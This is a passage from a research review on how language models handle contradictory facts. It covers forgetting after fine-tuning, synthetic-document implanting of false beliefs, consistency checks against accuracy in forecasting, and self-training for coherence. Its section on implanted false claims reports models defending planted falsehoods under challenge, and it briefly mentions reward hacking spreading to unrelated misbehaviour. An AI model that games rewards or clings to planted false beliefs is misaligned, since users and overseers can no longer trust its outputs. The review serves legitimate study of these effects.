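The results for small sets of contradictions are harder to interpret. When all the weights could change, training on 10 contradictions left fewer old facts intact than training on 100. With most of the other methods, 10 contradictions did less harm than 100, as we would expect if their number is what matters. Perhaps the harm came from training on so little text. Clemente and colleagues describe tests with 10 and 100 facts only for contradictions, so it is unclear how much harm 10 compatible facts would have done.

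*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) gives a reason to suspect that narrow training contributes to forgetting. In its experiments, 24 training steps on one repeated sentence changed the weights more than 24 steps spread over varied examples, and it cites evidence that forgetting increases with the size of the change. But all the facts it tested conflicted with the model's knowledge, so it can't show whether compatible facts would behave the same way.

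In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) made a model's recall of old facts collapse by training it on new facts that contradicted none of them. They first trained a small transformer on biographies of two groups of invented people, A and B. For each attribute, such as hometown, they split the possible answers in half and gave each group its own half. They then trained the model on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Its recall of facts about group A collapsed, partly recovered as it learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. The model never saw group A's biographies again, so the knowledge that returned must have survived in the weights. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of group A declined slowly without collapsing.

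The explanation starts from the overlap between keys. All questions about hometowns resemble each other, so learning one new answer also shifts the model's internal state on old questions. In a simplified network, the state *h* for an old fact initially changes at the rate

d*h*/d*t* = −αδ̄,

where α is the overlap that all keys share and δ̄ is the average gradient from the new facts. If the new answers all lie in one region, their gradients agree, and every old fact moves in the same direction.

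For example, suppose a model answers with the highest-scoring city, and for an old fact it scores Oslo 8, Turin 5 and Lima 3. If all the new answers are South American cities, training might add 6 to every such city, whatever the question. Lima would then score 9 and replace Oslo as the answer, but Oslo would still score higher than Turin. Subtracting the shared 6 would restore Oslo, the correct answer. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared shift in their transformer, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

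The recovery depends on normalization, the step in which a transformer rescales its internal state to a fixed size. When a large shift is shared across facts, this rescaling makes the details that distinguish one fact from another very small. Getting the new facts right requires those details, so training eventually shrinks the shift, which also makes the old facts accessible again.

Palit and colleagues found the same collapse in OLMo 2 1B, a pre-trained model with 1 billion weights. The old facts were statements the model already answered correctly, taken from the collection that Clemente and colleagues had used. Recall of these facts collapsed and then recovered when the new facts gave invented people random employers and home countries, but it did not recover when the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers. A product's type hints at its manufacturer, so the shared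 shift may have remained useful.

But many of the lost facts were still in the weights. Palit and colleagues took the change to each weight matrix and removed its largest rank-one part, the same kind of term that ROME adds. This restored most of the old facts, even in the run with real products. Removing a random rank-one matrix of the same size had no such effect.

A shift shared across the model's answers may partly explain what Clemente and colleagues saw. Ten contradictions have at most ten different answers, and training on them could pull the model's other answers towards those ten. The facts they call unrelated also come from the same collection as the contradictions, and such collections reuse sentence forms such as "X's mother tongue is Y". *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) considers three possible causes of forgetting: a habit of answering every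 question, a shortage of capacity, and overlap between internal representations. It concludes that overlap drives the interference.

However, Clemente and colleagues' damaged models had learned 99 to 100 percent of the contradictions, and in Palit and colleagues' runs with invented people, the shift had already receded by that stage. Either the shift persisted in the damaged models, as it did with the real products, or training had damaged the old facts individually. To help settle this, researchers could remove the largest rank-one part of the damaged models' weight changes and count how many facts return.

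The high learning rate could have worsened the damage to GPT-2 small. Clemente and colleagues used a rate of 0.0005 for that model, at least 50 times the rates they tried for GPT-2 XL, and Palit and colleagues found that higher rates deepen the collapse. But compatible facts did little harm to GPT-2 small, and contradictory facts also harmed GPT-2 XL, so a high learning rate does not explain why contradictory facts did more harm than compatible ones.

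Weight growth is a problem for editing methods. ROME's edits accumulate in one matrix, and the share of old facts the model retained fell from 89 percent after 10 edits to 15 percent after 1,000. Clemente and colleagues cite 2024 work by Huang and colleagues that linked such decline to growing weights in the edited layers. Limiting that growth allowed more edits with less damage.

The experiments give good evidence that training on 1,000 contradictions alone harms these models far more than training on 1,000 compatible facts. They don't separate the effect of contradiction itself from the effects of the longer training and larger weight changes it may require. A fairer comparison would train on compatible facts until the weights had moved as far as they do with contradictions.

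### False claims that hold under challenge

Larger models can learn contradictions without losing most of what they know. Slocum and colleagues implanted false claims, mostly in Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, by training on generated documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Unlike Clemente and colleagues, they did not count forgotten facts. But their models still wrote working plans for software, answered questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, and argued through multi-turn debates, which would be surprising after a loss of 80 percent.

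The model's size, the use of LoRA and the varied documents may all have helped. The web pages may have helped too, since *The Future of Facts* cites evidence that mixing in as little as one percent of pre-training data makes further training more stable. The number of contradictions also differed. Slocum and colleagues usually implanted one claim at a time, with a detailed account of a world in which it was true, while Clemente and colleagues trained on up to 1,000 bare sentences.

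To compare plausible claims with implausible ones, Slocum and colleagues divided their 24 claims into four groups:

- Events after the model's original training ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025.
- Events the training data covered, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022.
- Technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air.
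- Obvious falsehoods, such as the cube law of gravity.

Claims in the first three groups mostly persisted. The models used them when writing code or estimating quantities, and defended them when another model pointed out contradictions over four turns of debate. Obvious falsehoods were much less robust. When Slocum and colleagues showed a model full accounts of both the true and the false world and asked which was right, it often rejected the obvious falsehood.

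Before training, the original model was given the true and false versions of the claim as two answers to a multiple-choice question. On most measures, the probability it gave the false version explained about 60 percent of the variation in how well the claim later took hold. This resistance to a false claim depends on what the model already finds probable, so it would also make a misconception harder to correct.

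Across several model families, larger models accepted the false claims at least as readily as smaller ones. Slocum and colleagues also tested a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. The notice weakened the model's belief in only the obvious falsehoods, although the model could identify the documents as false when asked.

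Training the model to pretend did work. Each training conversation opened with an instruction to treat the false claim as true, and once the researchers removed the instruction, the model gave the true answer again. They suspect that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. Similarly, the one-weight network could fit two conflicting targets once it had an input to tell the sources apart. Clemente and colleagues recommend something similar for facts that change. People who learned that Pluto is no longer classed as a planet also remember that it used to be, and the two facts don't conflict because they apply to different times.

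A model can keep asserting an implanted claim when questioned, even if the claim has little influence on what the model learns later. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) adapted these tests for an implanted belief about reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in a task instead of doing it. Training a model on reward hacking can make it misbehave in unrelated situations too, and implanting the belief beforehand did not prevent this.

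### Whether edited models repair the contradiction

None of these studies reports an edited model that detected a conflict between a new fact and its older knowledge and then changed its weights to remove the conflict. Palit and colleagues' models did recover old facts without seeing them again, but this was a by-product of learning new facts that did not contradict anything they had already learned.

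Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model could still resolve a contradiction within a conversation. They named a well-known fact incompatible with the implanted claim and asked the model to respond. The models mostly kept the claim and argued that both could be true, often with vague appeals to a "nuanced understanding". Their answers sounded more consistent but left the contradiction unresolved.

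Some models that appear to recover a fact after a false edit probably never lost it. In one case, researchers used AlphaEdit to implant the false claim that Kansas voters had approved an amendment removing abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022. When a prompt warned the model that its recent training had included something false, it correctly answered that voters had defeated the amendment. AlphaEdit's changes were generally shallow, so the edit probably hadn't removed the original answer.

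Outside evidence changed answers much more than argument did. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, models often dropped the implanted claim. In most groups of claims, a similar search result supporting the falsehood could persuade the original model about as easily. Both cases are context-memory conflicts, where the prompt contradicts what the model has learned, and the models were following the prompt.

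Slocum and colleagues came closest to testing whether a model can correct itself without new evidence. They implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and asked it to think critically, question its knowledge and look for contradictions. It switched between the true and false claims during its reasoning in at most about 10 percent of cases. These switches were usually to the true claim when the falsehood was obvious, but to the false one when it was more plausible. They suggest that current training may not reward models for questioning what they have firmly learned, and that future training might.

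## Whether more consistent models are more accurate

A model can defend an implanted falsehood and keep its other answers consistent with it, but consistency and accuracy might still be correlated in ordinary models. Part of any such correlation follows from arithmetic, and consistency scores are easy to misread if this is not taken into account.

### How accuracy limits consistency

Suppose a test has 100 pairs of questions. In one pair, the first question is which of two plant genera has more species, and the second is which has fewer. If a model answers 80 percent of the 200 questions correctly, it makes 40 errors. If every error falls in a different pair, the model gets both answers right in 60 pairs. If the errors fall two to a pair, it gets both right in 80. So the model must get both answers right in between 60 and 80 percent of the pairs.

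*How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) calls this score consistency. It is stricter than checking whether the answers can all be true together. A model that gets both plant questions wrong gives compatible answers, but the pair still lowers its score.

To allow for accuracy, they calculate relative consistency. This is the probability that a model with equally many right answers, scattered at random over the questions, would complete no more pairs. With *n* pairs and *a* right answers, the probability of completing exactly *c* pairs is

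C(*n*, *c*) · C(*n* − *c*, *a* − 2*c*) · 2^(*a* − 2*c*) / C(2*n*, *a*),

where C(*x*, *y*) is the number of ways to choose *y* things from *x*. Relative consistency adds up these probabilities for every possible number of pairs up to the model's own.

One model might get 130 of 200 answers right and have 45 complete pairs, while another gets 150 right and has 55 complete pairs. If the right answers were scattered at random, the first model would have about 42 complete pairs and the second about 56. Their relative consistency is 93 percent and 37 percent, respectively. The second model has more right answers and more complete pairs, but it is slightly less consistent than expected from its accuracy.

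Johnson and Marasović acknowledge that the calculation assumes all questions are equally hard. If some pairs are easy and others hard, right answers will cluster in the easy pairs even if the model treats every question separately. High relative consistency is therefore weak evidence that a model connects related questions.

### Reworded questions

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 families of five questions. A typical base question states that the ground is wet if it is raining and that it is raining, then asks whether the ground is wet. One reformulation replaces the rule with its contrapositive, "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". Others ask whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet, or simply whether the ground is not wet, which reverses the right answer. A family counts as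 consistent only if the model gets all five versions right. The results from April 2026 were:

| Model | Base questions right | Families with all five right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
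| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

GPT-5.4-mini contradicted itself in two families out of five, about as many as its overall accuracy would predict. It answered almost all the base questions correctly, but those are easier than the reworded ones. It got both the base question and the contrapositive right in only 72.4 percent of cases, and both the base question and the double negation in 84.6 percent. The figures for each type of rewording imply that it answered about 91 percent of all 1,750 questions correctly. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have got all five versions right in 0.91⁵, or about 62 percent, of families and made at least one error in the other 38 percent.

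The higher reasoning setting raised GPT-5.4's score for complete families from 50 to 94 percent on nested negations, but lowered it from 92 to 20 percent on questions about "all" and "some". The model answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions about "all" and "some", and was wrong each time. Prompting either GPT model to think step by step, without the higher reasoning setting, hardly changed its consistency.

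Everyday rewording may cause less trouble. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) tested both models on 15 questions from public discussion of H5N1 bird flu, with five phrasings of each question and 30 runs of each prompt. The answers mostly kept the same meaning, but this doesn't show whether they were correct. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, found that o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes contradicted themselves even when comparing points on a line or reasoning about a family tree.

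Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested whether more consistent answers are more accurate. They asked 13 older models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, paraphrased questions with random sampling turned off. Average accuracy usually changed by less than five percentage points, but this hid many gains and losses on individual questions. For some models, the original wording and the majority of wordings gave different results on more than a fifth of the questions.

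On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, taking the majority result across all wordings of each question raised accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points over the average wording in all 13 models. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions on which no model reached 40 percent accuracy, it lowered accuracy in 11 of the 13. As expected, the vote helped where the models were usually right and mostly hurt where they were usually wrong. The SimpleQA method probably exaggerates this contrast, because the vote was between grades such as "correct" and "incorrect" rather than between the answers themselves. Different wrong answers were therefore counted together, and could outvote a correct answer that was more common than any one of them.

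The majority answer was also more accurate than the answer to the original wording in only 8 of 52 comparisons, perhaps because some of these published questions were in the models' training data. However, Faghih and colleagues report gains from a method in which the model itself paraphrases the question.

### Consistency without commitment

A model can avoid contradictions by rarely taking a position, which is known as vacuous consistency. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, tested four small models on 204 logic problems. For each problem, they asked whether a conclusion followed from the premises, and separately whether its negation did. They counted a contradiction when the probabilities of "yes" to the two questions added up to more than 1, and measured its size by the excess. A model that gives "yes" a low probability on both questions therefore shows no contradiction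 by this measure.

Qwen2.5-3B had by far the smallest average excess, 0.025. But one answer led clearly enough to count as a decision on only 7.4 percent of the problems, about 15. TinyLlama reached a decision on 79 percent and had an excess on every problem, and only 35 percent of its decisions were correct. Phi-2, the most accurate of the four models overall, had an average excess almost eight times Qwen's.

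In 62 of these problems, the premises do not settle the question, so declining to decide is correct. Qwen declined more than 90 percent of the time whether or not the premises settled the question, so its declining gave almost no indication of whether they did.

A forecaster can also be consistent and extremely confident without being accurate. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150 percent. Its probabilities follow the rules of probability, but its forecasts are terrible. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for training language models to be consistent, but they would combine this with an ordinary training objective to rule out such trivial solutions.

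### Ten checks on forecasts

Forecasting is a good place to compare consistency with accuracy, because researchers can check a model's probabilities against each other immediately and against events later. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) did both in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They used 242 questions from the prediction sites Manifold and Metaculus and 1,000 questions generated from news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended. They built groups of logically related questions from these and asked each question separately. They tested eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

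They measured inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a trader moves the probability of a claim from *p* to *q*, the trader gains ln(*q*/*p*) if the claim is true and ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) if it is false. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, and the trader moves both to 0.5. One of the two must be true and the other false, so the profit is

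ln(0.5/0.6) + ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ −0.18 + 0.22 = 0.04

either way. This is the guaranteed gain of accuracy dominance, measured with a logarithmic score. A forecaster fails a check if the guaranteed profit is 0.01 or more, which is roughly the profit from giving 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. The model o1-mini failed more than half of the negation checks.

The table lists the ten rules and, for each, the correlation across forecasters between this profit and the Brier score. A positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The letters stand for the probabilities of events P, Q and R.

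| Check | Rule | Prediction sites | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P + (not P) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Both wordings get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, P is at most Q | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | P + Q = (P or Q) + (P and Q) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | (P and Q) is at most P and at most Q, and at least P + Q − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | (P or Q) is at least P and at least Q, and at most P + Q | 0.14 | −0.24 |
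| But | (P or Q) = P + (Q but not P) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P × (Q given P) = (P and Q) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | P × (Q given P) × (R given P and Q) = (P and Q and R) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P = (P given Q) × Q + (P given not Q) × (not Q) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Only one correlation exceeds 0.9, and three of the news-question correlations are negative. A second measure, based on how much the forecasts differ from those of a consistent forecaster with random noise, gave higher combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

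A forecaster can pass some checks without giving an informative answer, which may explain part of this pattern. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who always says 50 percent passes the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks. By the rules in the table, this forecaster also passes four others, failing only the two conditional checks and the "but" check because, for example, 0.5 × 0.5 does not equal 0.5. On the news questions, these three checks have the highest correlations with accuracy. On the prediction-site questions, the two conditional checks still have the highest correlations, but the "but" check does not. A check seems to be a better guide to accuracy when a forecaster can't pass it by always answering 50 percent.

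Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger link in 15 newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They showed each model 60 days of returns for a share and asked for the probabilities of 14 related events on the next trading day, such as a return within a certain range. They calculated the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. The models' ranking by this profit almost matched their ranking by Brier score, with a correlation of 0.91.

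The differences in accuracy were small, however. The guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 to 0.199, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Some of the newer models' training data may also have included the outcomes, which would affect their accuracy scores.

Other comparisons found little or no link. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) reports that consistency doesn't necessarily correlate with standard performance measures across superhuman models with different designs. Paleka and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Harsh Raj and colleagues, who found almost no correlation between models' consistency when questions are paraphrased and their accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

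### A repair that improved only its own checks

Paleka and colleagues then tested whether making one forecaster more consistent would make it more accurate. Their program, ArbitrageForecaster, takes a question and generates others that are logically related to it. It gets a probability for each from GPT-4o-mini, finds the prices that would give a trader the largest guaranteed profit, and returns the new price for the original question. They also repeated the process up to four times, using the program's output as the next starting forecast.

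The repair isn't guaranteed to make a forecaster consistent. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. Combining neighbouring answers gives about 0.55 for the original question and 0.65 for the first paraphrase, which still differ. In practice, repeated rounds reduced violations of the checks the program used, most of all for negation. Correcting for negation and paraphrase together improved consistency on both. But there was no reliable improvement on other checks or in forecasting accuracy.

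The theorem on accuracy dominance guarantees that the repair improves the total score on all the questions in a group. The repair can still worsen the score on the original question, which is the only one a forecasting test counts. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to both a claim and its negation. The second answer implies a probability of 0.4 for the claim, and the repair returns 0.5. If the claim is true, the squared errors are 0.16 for the original answer, 0.36 for the implied one and 0.25 for the repaired one. The repaired answer's error is slightly below the average of the other two, 0.26, but above the original's. If a model handles the original question better than the negated or conditional versions, the repair mixes in worse information.

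### From a comparison of models to a change in one

The correlation across models could arise even if consistency does not improve accuracy. A more capable model may know more about the world and also handle negations and conditional questions better. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that this accounts for part of their result. For comparison, they correlated the models' error rates on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, with their Brier scores. The correlations were 0.55 on the prediction-site questions and 0.38 on the news questions, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for guaranteed profit.

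Training a model for accuracy can also make it more consistent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a model with 8 billion weights trained with rewards for accuracy but not for consistency. Its forecasts became more accurate, and its average violation on the ten checks, measured by guaranteed profit, fell by 15 percent. But its violations of the simplest rule, negation, rose by 46 percent.

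Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, avoids the comparison between models by looking for a link within each one. The test covers seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In one problem, several news sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and one of them may be careful or careless. The correct probability that it is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the source is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability of closure is

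0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation and compared the direct answer with the one calculated from the parts. On average the two differed by only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Several other models had larger gaps, and rewording the question didn't always remove them.

In all seven models, larger gaps went with larger errors in the direct answer (rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62). Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. Still, the gap can identify unreliable answers even when the correct ones are unknown.

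But the gap did not show which answer to trust. Over all the problems, the calculated answer was closer to the truth only 39 to 49 percent of the time, depending on the model. When the gap was large, the calculated answer was closer in 64 percent of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but in only 28 percent for Claude Haiku 5.5. Always using the calculated answer would make all seven models consistent on this test, but four of them would become less accurate on average. This is direct evidence against the direction premise in the argument for self-revision, at least for this kind of conflict.

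### What works with human forecasts

Research on human forecasters gives better reason to think that consistency can improve accuracy. In 2011 Guanchun Wang and colleagues combined nearly half a million probability estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 people. Many of the estimates broke the rules of probability. Their method moved the estimates to a nearby consistent set and gave more weight to people whose answers needed less correction or were closer to the consensus. The result was more accurate than a simple average. In 2013 Christopher Karvetski and colleagues asked forecasters for extra judgements on related events, used these to correct each person's probabilities, and gave more weight to the more consistent people. This improved on the simple average by up to 30 percent.

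These methods gain accuracy in two ways. Correcting a person's answers averages out some of their separate errors, and the weights favour people who are likely to know more. The weighting treats inconsistency as a sign of unreliability, so it can work even if correcting any one person's answers does little. Someone combining forecasts from several language models could use the same method before knowing any outcomes, and the close match between the two rankings in Andrews and Sarkar's test suggests it might help.

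Averaging is less promising for a single model, because it works best when errors are independent. In Andrews and Sarkar's main test model, GPT-OSS-120B, 95 percent of the answers were identical in all five runs, and averaging the runs made the forecasts only slightly more consistent. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt removed nearly all the inconsistency. The model may have worked out the probabilities together, or it may only have adjusted each answer to fit the ones it had already written.

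## Models trained on the consequences of their own beliefs

ArbitrageForecaster corrected a model's forecasts but did not change its weights, so the model would produce the same inconsistent probabilities next time. Training the model on what follows from its own answers is a more lasting repair. A model that places Anna Berg's birth in Oslo, and Oslo in Norway, could write that she was born in Norway and then learn from that sentence. This comes close to self-revision because the model receives no new evidence. *VAL-Bench* (2025) points out that researchers have no operation for measuring contradiction or consequence directly in a network's internal representations. The methods below therefore have the model write out statements or answers, which the training program uses.

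### Consistent authors, inconsistent majority

The most direct test is by Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*. They suspected that a model learns each sentence by something like a vote among the authors of its training text. Such a vote can produce contradictions even if every author is consistent. Suppose three authors rank three tennis players by height:

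| Ranking, tallest first | Maja is taller than Nora | Nora is taller than Olga | Olga is taller than Maja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maja, Nora, Olga | yes | yes | no |
| Nora, Olga, Maja | no | yes | yes |
| Olga, Maja, Nora | yes | no | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

The majority accepts all three sentences, which cannot all be true. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma.

To see whether models run into it, Betz and Richardson invented a language with 200 player names and two relations that can be read as "taller than" and "shorter than". They simulated 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors. Each author ranked some of the players and wrote only sentences that fitted this ranking, often drawing a conclusion from earlier sentences. In half of the societies, authors compared only players fairly close together in their ranking and left readers to infer the rest. Each society produced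 101,000 texts, on which Betz and Richardson trained a separate small transformer from scratch.

The researchers measured a model's belief by hiding the relation in a sentence and reading the probability the model gave to "taller". They compared this with the share of authors who agreed, counting an author without an expressible opinion as half a vote. When more than two thirds of the authors had an opinion they could express, the two figures typically differed by 10 to 15 percentage points. When no author had such an opinion, the models still often favoured one side strongly.

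The measure of inconsistency uses three sentences that cannot all be true. If their probabilities, from lowest to highest, are *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, the degree of violation is

*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1,

or zero if this is negative. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 give a violation of 0.2. Some models violated the rule in as many as one in five triples. Models tended to do so more often if their authors' vote shares did too, with a correlation of 0.54. Betz and Richardson conclude that the voting causes the inconsistency, although a correlation of that size leaves room for other causes.

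The rule comes from fuzzy logic and is stricter than the rules of probability. In the tennis example, each sentence has a vote share of two thirds, which violates the rule by one third. But the probabilities of three sentences that can't all be true only have to add up to 2 or less, and these vote shares add up to exactly 2. Someone who thought each author equally likely to be right would hold these probabilities. The contradiction appears only when someone treats 67 percent as a yes. Some of the inconsistency in the models may therefore have been ordinary uncertainty, and the accuracy dominance theorem doesn't guarantee any gain from removing that.

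### The self-training loop

In the second half of the study, the models trained on their own writing. Betz and Richardson modelled the process on reflective equilibrium. Each round had four steps:

1. Pick 200 sentences that the model strongly believes.
2. Have the model continue each one, producing five texts.
3. Keep well-formed sentences from the texts that the model itself scored highest, and discard the rest.
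4. Hide the relation in each remaining sentence and train the model to fill it in.

Betz and Richardson ran each model through the loop four separate times, for 600 rounds each time. As a baseline, they ran the same loop with texts from the original authors instead of the model's own.

Self-training sharply reduced violations, from about 15 percent of triples to under 4 percent in societies of 15 authors who disagreed a lot and left much unsaid. The baseline brought no comparable improvement, so extra training alone can't explain the result. The models that started out most inconsistent improved the most.

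The loop works because the models had learned to draw conclusions as well as to repeat opinions. Most sentences in a generated text were logically unrelated to the earlier ones, but far more followed from them than contradicted them. Sometimes a model wrote a conclusion to which it gave a low probability when asked directly. Training on that sentence raised the probability, and raised it more when the conflict was greater. In this sense, conflicts among the model's own outputs drove the revision, even though the loop never searches for contradictions.

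A model could also avoid violations by giving every sentence a probability of 50 percent. To check for this, Betz and Richardson tracked how firm the beliefs were, using the average of (1 − 2*x*)², where *x* is the probability given to a sentence. This is 0 if every probability is 50 percent and 1 if every probability is 0 or 100 percent. Most models began with firmer beliefs than their authors' votes supported. Self-training quickly made these beliefs much weaker, usually too weak, and then gradually made them firmer again, so the models did not become consistent just by moving every probability toward 50 percent. In some cases the beliefs ended up firmer than the votes. Betz and Richardson suggest that this may be justified once a model's beliefs have become more consistent, but they had no way to check.

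The beliefs changed most in the early rounds, and their distance from the starting point eventually levelled off. Models that were more consistent at the start changed less.

None of this shows that the models became more accurate. The texts contain only opinions about the players' heights, and as Betz and Richardson say, there is no "ground truth" for a model to approach. In the tennis example, reversing any one of the majority's three sentences restores consistency, but each choice reproduces a different author's ranking, and there are no facts by which to choose between them. Betz and Richardson propose adding true rankings in a later study, and they leave open whether the method would work on models trained on natural language.

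### Deductive closure training

Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, tried a related method on real facts, so they could measure accuracy. The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from them. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect some seed statements, either from a trusted source or from the model itself.
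2. Have the model write statements that each seed implies and others that contradict it.
3. Ask the model how likely each statement is to be true, including the seed.
4. Label all the statements true or false, choosing the most probable combination that respects the implications and contradictions.
5. Fine-tune the model on the statements with these labels.

For example, suppose the model assigns a 60 percent probability of being true to the seed "Country music originated in the United Kingdom". It assigns 30 percent to an implication, "Country music originated in Europe", and 80 percent to a contradiction, "Country music originated in the United States". If the seed is true, the implication must be true and the contradiction false, so the combination scores 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036. If the seed is false, each of the other two statements can be labeled true or false, and the best combination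 scores 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.224. The method therefore labels the seed false, even though the model originally rated it more likely true than false.

This determines which side to change, but in a lopsided way. A false seed puts no restriction on the other statements, so statements that contradict a seed count against it, while statements that support it don't count in its favour. The method can therefore reject a seed that the model believed, but never accept one that it disbelieved. It can accept an improbable implication, though, if the seed is probable enough.

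Akyürek and colleagues tested Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, on CREAK, a collection of true and false claims about people, places and things. The results are averages over three runs:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, only a prompt with a few labelled examples | 71.7% |
| The model's own seeds | 80.0% |
| Own seeds with implications and contradictions, without the consistency step | 77.5% |
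| Own seeds with implications and contradictions, full method | 83.5% |
| 20 trusted claims, ordinary fine-tuning | 77.2% |
| 20 trusted claims, full method | 80.6% |
| Trusted claims and own seeds together, full method | 84.9% |

Without trusted seeds, accuracy rose by 11.8 percentage points, but 8.3 points came from training on the model's own seeds alone, with no check on consistency. That training may just have taught the model the task, since this version of Llama 2 had not been trained to follow instructions. The remaining 3.5 points are within the variation between runs.

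The comparison between 77.5 and 83.5 percent is more informative, because both versions used 586 generated statements and differed only in whether the labels had to be consistent. This is good evidence that resolving contradictions can make a model more accurate, at least when its beliefs are already mostly right. The derived statements seem to help only when consistency is required, since without that requirement they did no better than the seeds alone.

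Trusted seeds helped less than one might expect, perhaps because there were only 20, with 40 statements derived from them. The method still improved on ordinary fine-tuning on the same claims by about 3 points, but this difference too is within the variation between runs.

In another version, Akyürek and colleagues let the model see the test claims without their labels. Training on related facts that the model wrote about each claim gave 84.5 percent accuracy. Adding implications and contradictions lowered this to 80.3 percent, but having the model double-check each logical link raised it to 85.5 percent, so the quality of the derived statements matters a good deal. Applying the same kind of reasoning to the test claims without training reached 77.7 percent. Akyürek and colleagues also checked 100 derived statements from the trusted-seed version by hand and found that 74 were valid. Double-checking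 kept 33, of which 27 were valid.

### Fewer contradictions at the same accuracy

CREAK also has 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland". Accepting both is a contradiction. Akyürek and colleagues report how often this happened and how often the model judged both claims correctly. Together with the accuracy, these figures imply how often it rejected both:

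| Training | Accepted both | Rejected both | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 18.4% | 63.2% |
| Own seeds | 20.4% | 28.8% | 72.2% |
| Own seeds and contradictions | 12.0% | 36.8% | 72.0% |
| Own seeds, implications and contradictions | 19.2% | 27.6% | 73.0% |

Adding contradictions to the seeds cut the share of contradictory pairs from 20.4 to 12.0 percent, but accuracy stayed the same. The model had become more likely to call any claim false, so it more often rejected both claims in a pair instead of picking the right one.

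A theorem in the paper helps explain how a model that is mostly right can learn from its own answers, without relying on contradictions. It covers a simplified version of the method that leaves out the consistency step. Suppose the model answers related questions correctly at least 80 percent of the time, and seeing a correct related answer multiplies its chance of answering the original question correctly by at least 1/0.8, or 1.25, on average. Then training on the model's own answers can't lower that chance. For example, if a correct related answer raises the chance from 40 to 50 percent, the chance after training is at least 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, even if wrong related answers contribute nothing.

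### Consequences of facts from outside

The method helped more with facts supplied from outside the model. Knowledge editing often changes a fact without changing what follows from it, and deductive closure training adds some of those consequences to the training data. Akyürek and colleagues tested this on MQUAKE, whose questions require combining an edited fact with others. For example, a model that learns that Rishi Sunak has replaced Boris Johnson as prime minister should also change its answer when asked who the prime minister's wife is.

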